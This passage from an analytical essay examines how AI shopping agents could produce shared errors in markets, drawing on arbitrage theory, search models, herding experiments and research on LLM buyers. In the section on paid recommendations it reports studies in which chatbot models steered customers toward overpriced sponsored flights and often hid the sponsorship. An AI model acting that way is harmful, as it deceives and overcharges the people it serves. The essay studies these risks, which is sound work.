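*The Law of One Price in Financial Markets* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) explains why arbitrage doesn't correct this kind of error for aspirin. Suppose some shoppers wrongly believe that Bayer is better than an identical store brand, so Bayer costs twice as much. Trademark law stops anyone from repackaging the store brand as Bayer. There is no practical way to sell a consumer product short, and nobody can predict when the shoppers will realize their mistake.

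Mistakes about taste are even harder to bet against. Bayer's buyers are wrong about a fact that a newspaper could report. Suppose instead that agents buy four-slice toasters for many people who would prefer two-slice ones. Even if a speculator could short four-slice toasters, the bet would pay off only if the agents changed their habits, and nothing has to reveal their mistake the way a company's profits eventually reveal that its shares are overpriced. The speculator can't buy up two-slice toasters and resell them either, because the people who would prefer them shop through the same agents.

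Correction is unreliable even in finance. *The End of Behavioral Finance* (Thaler, 1999) lists conditions for it, including that mistaken investors don't control too much of the money and that short selling costs nothing. Lamont and Thaler describe a case in which the technology company 3Com sold some shares in its subsidiary Palm. Each 3Com share would soon entitle its owner to about 1.5 Palm shares, so it should have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. On the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. Newspapers explained the mistake the next day, but it took months to disappear because Palm shares were hard to borrow for short selling.

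If one agent makes most purchases and misjudges what people want, the first of Thaler's conditions fails too, because the mistaken buyer controls most of the money.

### Shoppers who still check

Markets can work well even if many buyers are careless. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong 2015) surveys models in which "savvy" buyers compare every offer and the others buy from a random seller. In the version Armstrong takes from Varian, identical sellers choose between a high price, which earns more from the buyers who come to them anyway, and a lower price to win the savvy buyers. Salop and Stiglitz (1977) published a closely related analysis.

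Suppose there are two sellers, the product is worth $100 to everybody, and it costs nothing to make. Let k be the share of buyers who are attentive. A seller that charges $100 sells only to its half of the inattentive buyers. In equilibrium, every price that a seller might charge has to earn the same profit as that:

p × [k(1 − F) + (1 − k)/2] = 100 × (1 − k)/2

Here F is the probability that the rival charges less than p. Solving for F gives these average prices:

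| Share of buyers who are attentive | Average price paid by inattentive buyers | Average price paid by attentive buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 |
| 10% | $90 | $87 |
| 50% | $55 | $45 |
| 90% | $16 | $9 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

When half the buyers are attentive, the other half save $45 without doing anything. An AI agent could easily be one of the attentive buyers, since it can compare prices with very little effort. In that case, delegating purchases to AI would protect people who still shop for themselves.

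However, this model is about overcharging for a product whose value everyone agrees on. If an agent misjudges which headphones people want, attentive shoppers who choose B for themselves don't change what the agent buys for others. They can at most keep B's maker in business.

Armstrong also gives an example in which buyers who know what suits them make everyone else worse off. Each of two products suits a random half of buyers, who value it at $200, and is worthless to the other half. If nobody can tell which product suits them, everyone buys the cheaper one. Competition then drives the price to zero, and the average buyer gains $100. If everybody can tell, sellers can charge more to people who value only one of the products. The average gain then falls to $50, although the share of buyers who get a product that suits them rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Agents that know little about which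 products suit their users could therefore save people money, like some of the errors discussed earlier that lowered prices, while making sales a worse guide to what people want.

### When sellers can tell buyers apart

Attentive buyers protect inattentive ones only if sellers have to charge everyone the same price. Armstrong shows that if sellers can charge the two groups different prices, attentive buyers pay the cost of production and inattentive buyers pay the full monopoly price. In the example above, those prices are $0 and $100, no matter how many buyers are attentive.

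Shops can already identify agents that order through checkouts designed for software. But a seller that talks to an agent may be able to learn much more than that.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, a buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no figure for what they would pay. In the other half, it had a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Another copy of the model then read the conversation and estimated the user's willingness to pay, which the researchers had set at six levels from $50 to $500. The slope below is the average increase in the estimate when the true figure rises by a dollar:

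| What the buyer agent had | Slope |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | 1.00 |
| A description without any financial words | 0.85 |
| A description, with clues to identity removed from the conversation afterward | 0.93 |
| A secret budget | 0.21 |

Hiding who the user was made little difference, because the agent's questions revealed it. The agent shopping for the student questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the one shopping for the audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99. The leak is hard to prevent because an agent that shops as its user would is doing what the user asked.

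The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. The researchers also decided how much each invented person would pay, so the experiment shows that a model can infer what they thought a graduate student would spend. Estimating this for a real student would probably be harder. The seller's list prices didn't vary with the buyer, so nobody was overcharged.

If sellers did use such estimates to set personal prices, a producer could no longer infer from one price ratio what another download is worth to everyone who buys both gum and downloads. Jack and Meg made the same trade-off between the two only because they faced the same prices.

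### Sending it back

A person who gets the wrong product can return it, but only if they notice the mistake and think a return is worth the trouble. If an agent pays $9 for a course book that is worth $6 to a student, returning it gains the student $3, which may not justify a trip to the post office. Small errors can therefore persist even if they affect millions of people. Some larger errors are hard to notice because few people know what the agent could have bought instead. In Anthropic's experiment, people whose agents got worse deals rated those deals just as fair.

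Returns also reveal less than one might expect. Take the earlier example in which half of a million buyers want headphones A and half want B, but the agent has a 60 per cent chance of buying A for any of them:

| | Headphones A | Headphones B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sold | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Sold to people who wanted the other pair | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Returns, if a fifth of those people exchange their pair | 60,000 | 40,000 |
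| Return rate | 10% | 10% |
| Final sales after exchanges | 580,000 | 420,000 |

The exchanges remove only a fifth of the error in sales. A and B have the same return rate, so neither maker can tell from returns that the agent favors A. The maker of B would have to find out why people returned A, but only the maker of A has those customers' details.

Returns should correct mistakes about quality better than mistakes about fit. If the agent often buys headphones that break, their maker will get many returns and bad reviews whoever the customers are.

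### What competition corrects

Makers of neglected products can cut their prices. If the agent overvalues headphones A by $10 for everybody, the maker of headphones B can charge $10 less than A to win back the customers who want its product. Sales of both then return to what people's own wants would produce. But the prices now contain the error, so anyone comparing them would conclude that buyers value A's design at $10 more than B's. The maker of B also has less money to improve its design.

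Markets are better at correcting foolish bids than wrong valuations. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only so that a buyer couldn't bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller couldn't accept less than its cost. With that restriction, the programs achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, a replication, found that the result depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules, so random bidders may not do as well in every kind of market.

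In any case, the experimenters gave the programs the correct values. The market for course books shows what can happen when agents lack that information. The total gain from trade is what the books are worth to their buyers minus what they were worth to their owners. If the right 24 students buy, it is $207. If agents that can't tell the students apart buy 31 books for random students, as in the earlier example, it averages only $116, or 56 per cent of what was possible. Yet the market is perfectly efficient by the agents' valuations, because no agent or owner expects to gain from another trade.

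A competing agent that knew the students better could serve them better. This is probably the most promising correction, but it requires users to recognize the better agent. People in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment could hardly do that. Companies might therefore find it easier to compete on price or convenience, which users can judge for themselves.

### When platforms and sellers learn the agent's habits

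Competition can also make the error worse if sellers try to get the agent to choose their products instead of trying to please the user. ACES showed that rewriting a product's description can increase its sales without any change to the product. This could help a good product whose listing was unclear, but makers of bad products can rewrite their listings too.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a market in which one AI agent buys for everybody. The agent's biases are based on experiments including ACES. A platform and six sellers learn by trial and error what earns them the most money. The sellers' products differ in quality, and each has a fixed price based on its cost. Sellers choose how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent and how much to pay for a prominent position. The platform chooses how much those payments affect the ranking and which products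 get a badge.

| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Only the sellers, while the platform ranks by quality | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

In the simulation, tailored descriptions help consumers when the platform ranks by quality. Better products earn more per sale, so their sellers can spend more on descriptions, which draws the agent toward those products. When payments determine the ranking, sellers of poor products can buy the positions the agent favors, and the worst product's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent. The platform and the sellers never communicate, so a competition authority looking for an agreement between them wouldn't find one.

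The size of the loss depends on an extreme assumption about how heavily the agent weights a product's position on the page. With the published weights, being first adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the best product scores only about 0.05 more than the worst for quality and price combined. Position bias alone accounts for a 29.4 per cent loss. This effect would be weaker if people used several models with different position biases. Shoppers in the simulation also can't leave a platform that serves them badly, and sellers can't compete on price.

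In the simulation, correcting the agent's biases reduced the harm much more than frequent human intervention did. When the agent considered only quality and price, the extra loss from the platform and sellers adapting together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. When people independently overrode half of the agent's choices, consumers still lost 15.1 per cent.

Reducing the number of mistakes isn't always enough. In Ning's simulation, the calculator made AI buyers more accurate, but in the equilibrium worst for consumers, consumer surplus was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with verified total prices. The kind of mistake also matters, because an agent that errs rarely, but mostly on the offers with the highest markups, gives sellers a reason to make more such offers. The ranking is fragile, but verified totals stayed ahead when Ning fixed the sellers' strategies and tested them on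 16 new scenarios.

Platforms also decide what kind of AI to offer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* compares an agent that chooses for the user with an assistant that recommends the two best products and lets the user decide. Both have perfect information about what each person wants, but even an accurate shortlist can leave people worse off if they give too much weight to whatever stands out. In a made-up example, you used to pay $130 for headphones worth $200 to you. They now cost $120, and the assistant also shows you a pair worth $160 to you for $95. If you focus on the lower price and count only half of the $40 difference in quality, you switch to save $25. Your gain falls from $70 to $65, although keeping your usual pair would have raised it to $80.

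The agent would have avoided this mistake. In the model, a platform that hosts the best and middle products and earns commission only on those earns at least as much from the agent as from the assistant. But even the AI design the platform prefers can leave both the platform and consumers as a group worse off than the best arrangement without AI, because sellers adjust their prices.

### Paid recommendations

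An operator can also tell its model what to favor. In Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington had 23 models act as the assistant on a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require it. A customer asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rates for some of the newer models were:

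| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 per cent of customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. Both groups had asked for the same trip, and the sponsored flight had no advantage to justify its price, even for rich customers, to whom $600 matters less. Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests usually reduced the rate, but with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini it raised the rate in most cases, often to over 90 per cent.

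The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so no airline gained overall. A real site would promote the same paying airlines to all its customers, which would create a shared bias. Complaints are unlikely to correct it, because customers often wouldn't know that anyone had paid. In another test, customers asked to book a flight that wasn't sponsored. When the models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

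These models worked for the travel site, and an agent that a person chooses and pays for might be more loyal to that person. But *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, so companies that make general assistants may face a similar conflict of interest.

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test with ten models whose weights are public and two older OpenAI models. The public models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0 per cent. When the customer first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, these rates fell to 1.0 per cent and zero. The request is only about 30 tokens (word fragments) long.

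So an attentive customer can easily avoid the bias, but this may not help anyone else. Asking for a table identifies the customer as attentive, and the site can answer that request honestly while still steering everyone else. Armstrong describes a model in which salespeople steer inattentive buyers toward whichever seller pays the highest commission. Sellers with higher prices pay higher commissions, so these buyers end up with the most expensive product. In that model, attentive buyers still bring prices down for everyone, but only because each seller charges all buyers the same price.

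### Who pays to check?

In the earlier example with two sellers, we took the share of attentive buyers as given. Suppose instead that comparing the two prices takes time worth $5, and each buyer decides whether to do it. In the stable equilibrium where some buyers compare, about 95 per cent do, and everyone spends about $10 in total, including the value of any time spent comparing. The share can't reach 100 per cent because if everybody compared, both sellers would charge the same price and nobody would gain by comparing.

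Armstrong credits Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), who wrote about financial markets, with emphasizing this problem. Traders can't recover the cost of their research if prices already reflect everything it would reveal, so some traders must remain uninformed for research to be profitable.

The example has another equilibrium, in which nobody compares and both sellers charge $100. No single buyer can gain by comparing, because there is no better offer to find. If comparing costs more than about $10.40, this is the only equilibrium.

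AI agents make comparing prices much easier, which should help avoid that outcome. Checking the agent's judgment is more expensive, because somebody has to try products that it didn't choose. Suppose that an agent's bias costs each of a million users $3 a year, and that a proper test of the agent would cost $200,000. If the test led to a correction, it would save users $3 million in the first year, 15 times what it cost, but no individual would pay $200,000 to save $3. A trader who spends that much to discover that a share is overpriced can recover the money by selling enough shares short, whereas a shopper who discovers that the agent overrates headphones A can only stop buying them.

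A reviewer or a rival company could pay for the test and sell the results, but people could benefit from the findings without paying. The agent's developer is better placed to run the test because it can spread the cost over all its users and already has data on their purchases. It has a good reason to fix mistakes that would make customers leave, less reason to look for mistakes that customers can't notice, and a reason not to fix mistakes that sellers pay for.

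## What happens when agents also follow each other?

Testing an agent properly is expensive, but looking at what other people have bought is free. Shops encourage this by displaying sales ranks, star ratings and review counts, which agents also read. So far we have mostly treated each purchase as a separate decision. If agents also respond to earlier purchases, a mistake in one order can cause mistakes in the next, and even errors that start out independent may not cancel out.

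### Why a crowd forms

Suppose nine out of ten agents buy the same headphones. They may all have made the same mistake, as copies of one model often do. In that case, they would have bought the same pair even if none could see what the others were doing.

The agents may also have learned from one another. An agent with little evidence of its own can reasonably treat other buyers' purchases as a sign of quality. If the shop hid its sales figures, these agents would again spread their purchases across more products.

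Or their users may gain from owning what others own. This is unlikely with headphones but common with game consoles, which are more fun if your friends have the same one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, think such gains are why the Beta video system lost out, though it was the better technology. Hiding the sales figures wouldn't help here, and neither would telling everyone which console is technically best. But people who buy the popular console for this reason do want it, so the demand that producers see is real.

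When nobody gains from agreeing, only learning from others can turn independent errors into a shared one. Two papers from 1992 explain how this can happen even if everyone is rational.

### How a quarter of crowds go wrong

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants. Restaurant A starts with a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person then gets a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favor B, but the one person whose hint favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, which leaves A's slight initial advantage, so the second person goes there too. Since the second person would have gone to A whatever their hint was, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them.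 All 100 people end up at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

This is an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each chooser rationally ignores their own information and copies those before them. Bikhchandani and colleagues worked out how often a cascade leads to the wrong option. Suppose headphones A and B cost the same and A is better for everybody. Each buyer has some private evidence, such as a friend's opinion, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Buyers arrive one by one and see what earlier buyers chose, but not why. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

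The first buyer follows their own evidence and buys A 70 per cent of the time. The second can work out what the first buyer's evidence was. If their own agrees, they buy the same pair, and if it conflicts, they toss the coin. The chances after two buyers are therefore:

- both bought A: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- both bought B: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- one bought each: 0.21

Now suppose that both bought B and the third buyer's evidence favors A. Two purchases of B are 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05, times as likely if B is better than if A is. The third buyer's own evidence favors A by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so they buy B. They would also have bought B if their evidence had favored it, so the fourth buyer learns nothing from the third, and everyone after that buys B as well. If the first two bought different pairs, their choices cancel out and the third buyer starts afresh.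 The share of sequences that end in a wrong cascade is:

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 24.7%

After ten buyers, there is only a 0.04 per cent chance that no cascade has begun. Better evidence makes a wrong cascade less likely, but the risk remains considerable:

| Accuracy of each buyer's evidence | Buyers who choose wrongly on their own | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
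| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Following others helps the typical buyer a little, since about 75 per cent of later buyers get the better headphones instead of 70 per cent. But it makes sales a much worse guide for producers. If a million buyers each followed their own evidence, A would get about 700,000 sales, leaving no doubt about which pair was better. In a cascade, almost all the sales go to one pair, which is the better one 75 per cent of the time. The majority choice of three independent buyers would be right 78 per cent of the time, so producers can learn less from a million sales in a cascade than from three independent ones.

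Banerjee calls this harm to later choosers the *herd externality*. People who don't yet know their place in line may all agree that the first few should choose without seeing what others chose. If the first 99 headphone buyers did that and everyone else followed the majority, the majority would be wrong less than 1 time in 10,000.

Cascades are also fragile. In our example, a buyer who joins a cascade on B against their own evidence is only about 57 per cent confident that B is better, even if a million people have already bought it. If a newspaper review favored A and was as reliable as one buyer's private evidence, anyone whose own evidence also favored A would switch to it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions can change abruptly.

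That argument requires buyers to understand that most of the million purchases contain no information. A shopping agent might instead treat them as a million separate opinions and disregard the review. It would make a similar mistake with copies of a single model. If ten copies relied on the same evidence, which is right 70 per cent of the time, their ten purchases would be no more informative than one. An agent that treated them as independent judgments would put the odds that the copies were right at about 4,800 to 1.

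### What a moving price does

In both 1992 models, an option's price stays the same however many people choose it. In a financial market, buying pushes up the price, which gives the next trader a reason not to follow. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that this price change prevents herding if traders are uncertain only about how a piece of news affects an asset's value.

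Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, and each trader again has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. After every purchase, a dealer raises the price to what the trades so far suggest the asset is worth. The first trader has good news and buys at $50, so the price rises to $70. If the second trader has bad news, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they value the asset at $50, so they sell. If the second trader buys instead, the price rises to $84. A third trader with bad news would then value the asset at $70 and sell, whereas the third headphone buyer would have followed the crowd. Every trade still reveals what the trader knows, so the price keeps improving.

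Herding can return if the dealer doesn't know whether there has been any news. The last two columns of the table use the settings of a laboratory experiment in which the dealer thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance of news. Traders who receive news know there has been some and that 95 per cent of trades come from people who have received it too.

| Purchases so far | Price if the dealer knows there is news | Value to a trader with bad news | Price if the dealer doubts there is news | Value to a trader with bad news |
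|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $30 | $50 | $30 |
| 1 | $70 | $50 | $54 | $49 |
| 2 | $84 | $70 | $58 | $69 |

After two purchases, the doubtful dealer has raised the price so little that even a trader with bad news should buy. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because dealers give less weight to trades they know are uninformative. But if dealers are also unsure how good the traders' information is, herding can cause serious mispricing for a while. Shopping agents could easily create that uncertainty, since a seller with 1,000 orders may not know whether they came from many models or one.

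Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that the objection about prices doesn't rule out cascades if investors can choose when to act instead of waiting for a fixed turn. They also answer a second objection, that herds disappear if people can choose how much to invest, because the size of an investment can reveal how confident the investor is. The second objection has little force in retail anyway, since most shoppers buy either one toaster or none.

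### Do shop prices adjust?

For most products, shop prices don't adjust in the way Avery and Zemsky require. A shop doesn't raise the price of headphones from $50 to $70 because one person bought a pair. If it did, the next customer would buy them elsewhere. The factory can also usually make more at the same cost. High sales volume may make a popular product cheaper by spreading the cost of its design over more units.

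Prices do respond to demand when supply is limited. Airlines charge more as a flight fills up, and in the simulated freight market described earlier, AI shippers turned to a carrier's rivals as its price rose. This may matter because travel is a large part of what agents buy. However, an airline raises a fare because seats are running out, not because earlier bookings revealed anything about the flight's quality. The higher fare discourages followers, but it would be a coincidence if it rose by the right amount to make each traveler rely on their own information.

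Unlike the restaurants in Banerjee's example, shops have reviews by people who have tried the product. If a cascade forms around headphones that soon break, bad reviews can end it. Reviews are less useful for products that few people have bought. Suppose that product A satisfies 80 per cent of its buyers and product B would satisfy 90 per cent. A has 10,000 reviews and B has three, one of them a complaint about late delivery. A cautious agent will probably keep buying A, so B will get few of the reviews that could show it is better.

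The cascade models also assume that one option is better for everybody, so they apply more to quality than to fit with a buyer's tastes. If half of buyers prefer A and half prefer B, sales figures help an agent very little in choosing for a particular person. An agent that treats popularity as a sign of fit will give people with unusual tastes what most people like.

### People in the laboratory

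In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with two urns. One contained two light balls and one dark, and the other two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six people took turns to draw a ball privately and then announce which urn they thought it came from. Each ball had a two-thirds chance of indicating the right urn, and correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds where they were possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

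People herd much less when the price responds to earlier trades. In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino (2005) had students trade an asset in sequence at such a price. The students rarely herded, as the theory predicts, but they sometimes ignored their information and didn't trade, or traded against the market, which the theory doesn't explain. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found similar results in an internet experiment with more than 6,400 people. A flexible price prevented herding, but so many people traded against the crowd that the price seldom reached the right value even after 20 decisions.

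Cipriani and Guarino then recruited 32 professionals from financial institutions in London for *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. In some rounds, the dealer doubted that there was news, which meant herding could be profitable. The professionals herded more in those rounds, but less than the theory suggests.

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported the best-known experiment with consumer products. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else into eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

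Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, came 26th in the group that couldn't see downloads, but first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

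Music Lab resembles online shopping more than the trading experiments do. Tastes in music differ, the site ranked the songs, and their price stayed at zero however popular they became. A record company that observed only one of the eight worlds would have had a poor idea of what listeners wanted, even though every listener chose for themselves.

### Language models in a trading experiment

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the London professionals. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro nearly the same instructions as the professionals. A white signal meant that the asset was probably worth 100, a blue signal meant that it was probably worth nothing, and both were right 70 per cent of the time. Before each trade, the models received the price and the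 history of trades and chose what they would do for each possible signal.

| | Professionals | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| **Dealer knows there is news** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the crowd | 5% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% |
| **Dealer doubts there is news** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% |
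| Traded against the crowd | 2% | 0% |

Most of the remaining decisions involved not trading after at least one signal. Hansen and Lee had to use simulation to estimate how often the professionals went with or against the crowd. They conclude that AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

But the models mostly avoided herding by ignoring useful information in earlier trades. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. After a blue signal, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30, which would have been correct if nobody had traded yet. Given the trading history, the asset was worth 83, so the model should have bought. Ignoring the history also explains why models sometimes traded against the crowd. After several purchases had pushed the price above 70, they judged the asset overpriced whichever signal they received.

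Hansen and Lee also tested a fixed price, which is closer to how shops sell things. The models followed their own signals more than 99 per cent of the time, although herding would have been more profitable in about a third of the decisions.

The models behaved very differently when the prompt included information on when herding was profitable. With the doubtful dealer, they herded in 47 per cent of decisions and earned about four times as much on average as before. Hansen and Lee simulated longer markets with traders who behaved like this. The price usually approached the right value faster than with the original models, but in a few markets the traders followed an early mistake and the price ended up almost as wrong as possible. A company that improves how its agents use sales data could likewise get better typical results but also rare large errors.

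Shopping agents can still be influenced by what other people buy. In the mock-shop experiments, models responded to ratings and badges, sometimes very strongly. These put the same kind of information next to the product that models in the trading experiment had to work out from a list of trades when judging an asset's value.

The experiment also gave each trader an independently drawn signal. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make market reactions more diverse, but that only works if the private information differs between agents. If a million copies of a shopping agent read the same product page, they can all choose the same product without any of them following another. Hansen and Lee call this "spurious herding" and don't study it, but one of their tests shows how it could arise. They changed the colors so that red meant good news and green meant bad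 news. Claude 3.5 then bought on bad news and sold on good news every time, presumably because it had learned in training to associate green with gains. The newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected.

All four models are now old, and other research is less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models trading in simulated asset markets, concludes that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will arise and that profit-seeking models may make markets more volatile.

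### Do AI errors spread to people?

People who take advice from AI may also pick up its errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because Spiro measured error as the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Two excellent forecasters who both gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from other research, so the gap may be partly due to different questions.

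To see whether the errors had spread, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but they also moved toward the truth, as one would expect as more information became available, and this explained most of the shift. For every 10 points by which a model's forecast differed from the community's earlier one, the community moved an extra 0.2 points toward the model. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the model to 0.7 points toward it.

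This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It compared the first community forecast after 1 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, with the forecasts of later models. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters who did much better than any of the three models, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment than someone shopping for a kettle does.

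Before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus tended to overestimate the same categories of question as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models' errors came from human writing. This is far from certain because there were only five categories. If it is true, some errors that AI models share were already common among people, and delegation would make them harder to correct but would not have created them.

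### The loop through rankings and reviews

Shopping agents can influence one another without communicating. Suppose an agent buys headphones A for somebody who would have preferred B. The order raises A's sales rank, and the user may later write a review. Another agent, perhaps from a different company, sees that A ranks higher and has more reviews than B, and buys it for its own user. People who see the same figures also buy A, which raises its rank further.

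Researchers have measured some of these links but not others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents' orders raise a product's sales rank and review count | Almost certain if shops count these orders, but the size of the effect is apparently unmeasured |
| Ratings, review counts and badges affect agents' choices | Measured in mock shops |
| Other people's choices affect what people choose | Measured in Music Lab and in laboratory experiments |
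| AI errors spread to people's own judgments | Not detected on Metaculus, in a study that could easily have missed them |
| The whole loop in a real shop | Apparently unmeasured |

We can still estimate how much the loop might amplify an error. Go back to the market in which half of all buyers want A and half want B, but the agent picks A 60 per cent of the time. Let s be the delegated share, and suppose that people who shop for themselves initially make no errors. Without a loop, A gets 10s percentage points too much of the market. Now suppose that every extra point of market share makes agents g points more likely to choose A, and people h points more likely. The excess settles at:

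10s / [1 − sg − (1 − s)h]

| Delegated share | No loop | Only agents follow sales (g = 0.5) | Agents and people follow sales (g = h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 1.1 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 6.7 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |

The values of g and h are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. When agents make few purchases, they can hardly amplify one another's errors, and most of the amplification comes from people. A shop's ranking can therefore pass an agent's bias on to customers who have never used AI.

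The loop can also create an error where there was no bias. Suppose A and B each start with one sale, and every later buyer chooses A with a probability equal to its share of sales so far. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so half the time one product ends up with more than three quarters of the market. A million more buyers don't correct this, because they are responding to the luck of the first few. If buyers follow sales less closely, the effect of early luck fades, but this can take a long time. With g at 0.9 and every purchase delegated, a lead of 10 points after 100 sales would still be about 4 points, on average, after a million.

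In financial markets, programs that react to one another within seconds can cause a flash crash. The retail loop is much slower, because parcels have to arrive and people have to write reviews, but its effects may last longer. Suppose that agents make all purchases, g is 0.5 and A has reached 70 per cent of total sales because of the agent's bias. The developer then removes the bias. If the shop ranks products by all their sales to date, A would still have 64 per cent of total sales when that total had doubled, and 60 per cent when it had quadrupled. If the shop ranked products by last week's sales instead, the error would fade much sooner, although A would keep the reviews it had gained.

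## What happened where programs already trade or buy for many?

On 7 and 8 August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares with similar formulas lost heavily, although the US stock market rose on both days. Programs have traded shares since the 1990s, so financial markets provide much more evidence than shops do of what happens when automated buyers act alike. Some of that evidence is alarming, but programs have also made prices more accurate. A few other cases come from house buying, electric cars and advertising.

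### Funds with similar formulas

The funds were meant to be "market-neutral". They bought shares that a formula rated as attractive and sold short an equal value of shares it rated as unattractive, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. But the following week, newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost between 5 and 30 per cent for the month.

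Funds keep their formulas secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple substitute. Every day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, which is profitable if prices tend to bounce back. Its returns for the week were:

| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
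| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost a total of 6.85 per cent from Tuesday to Thursday, a fall of 7.6 standard deviations judging by its behavior in 2006. Over the whole week it lost only 0.43 per cent.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. It would have sold the shares its formula ranked highly and bought back the ones it had shorted, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their positions to limit their losses, and prices moved further. All of this could happen without any change in the companies' prospects.

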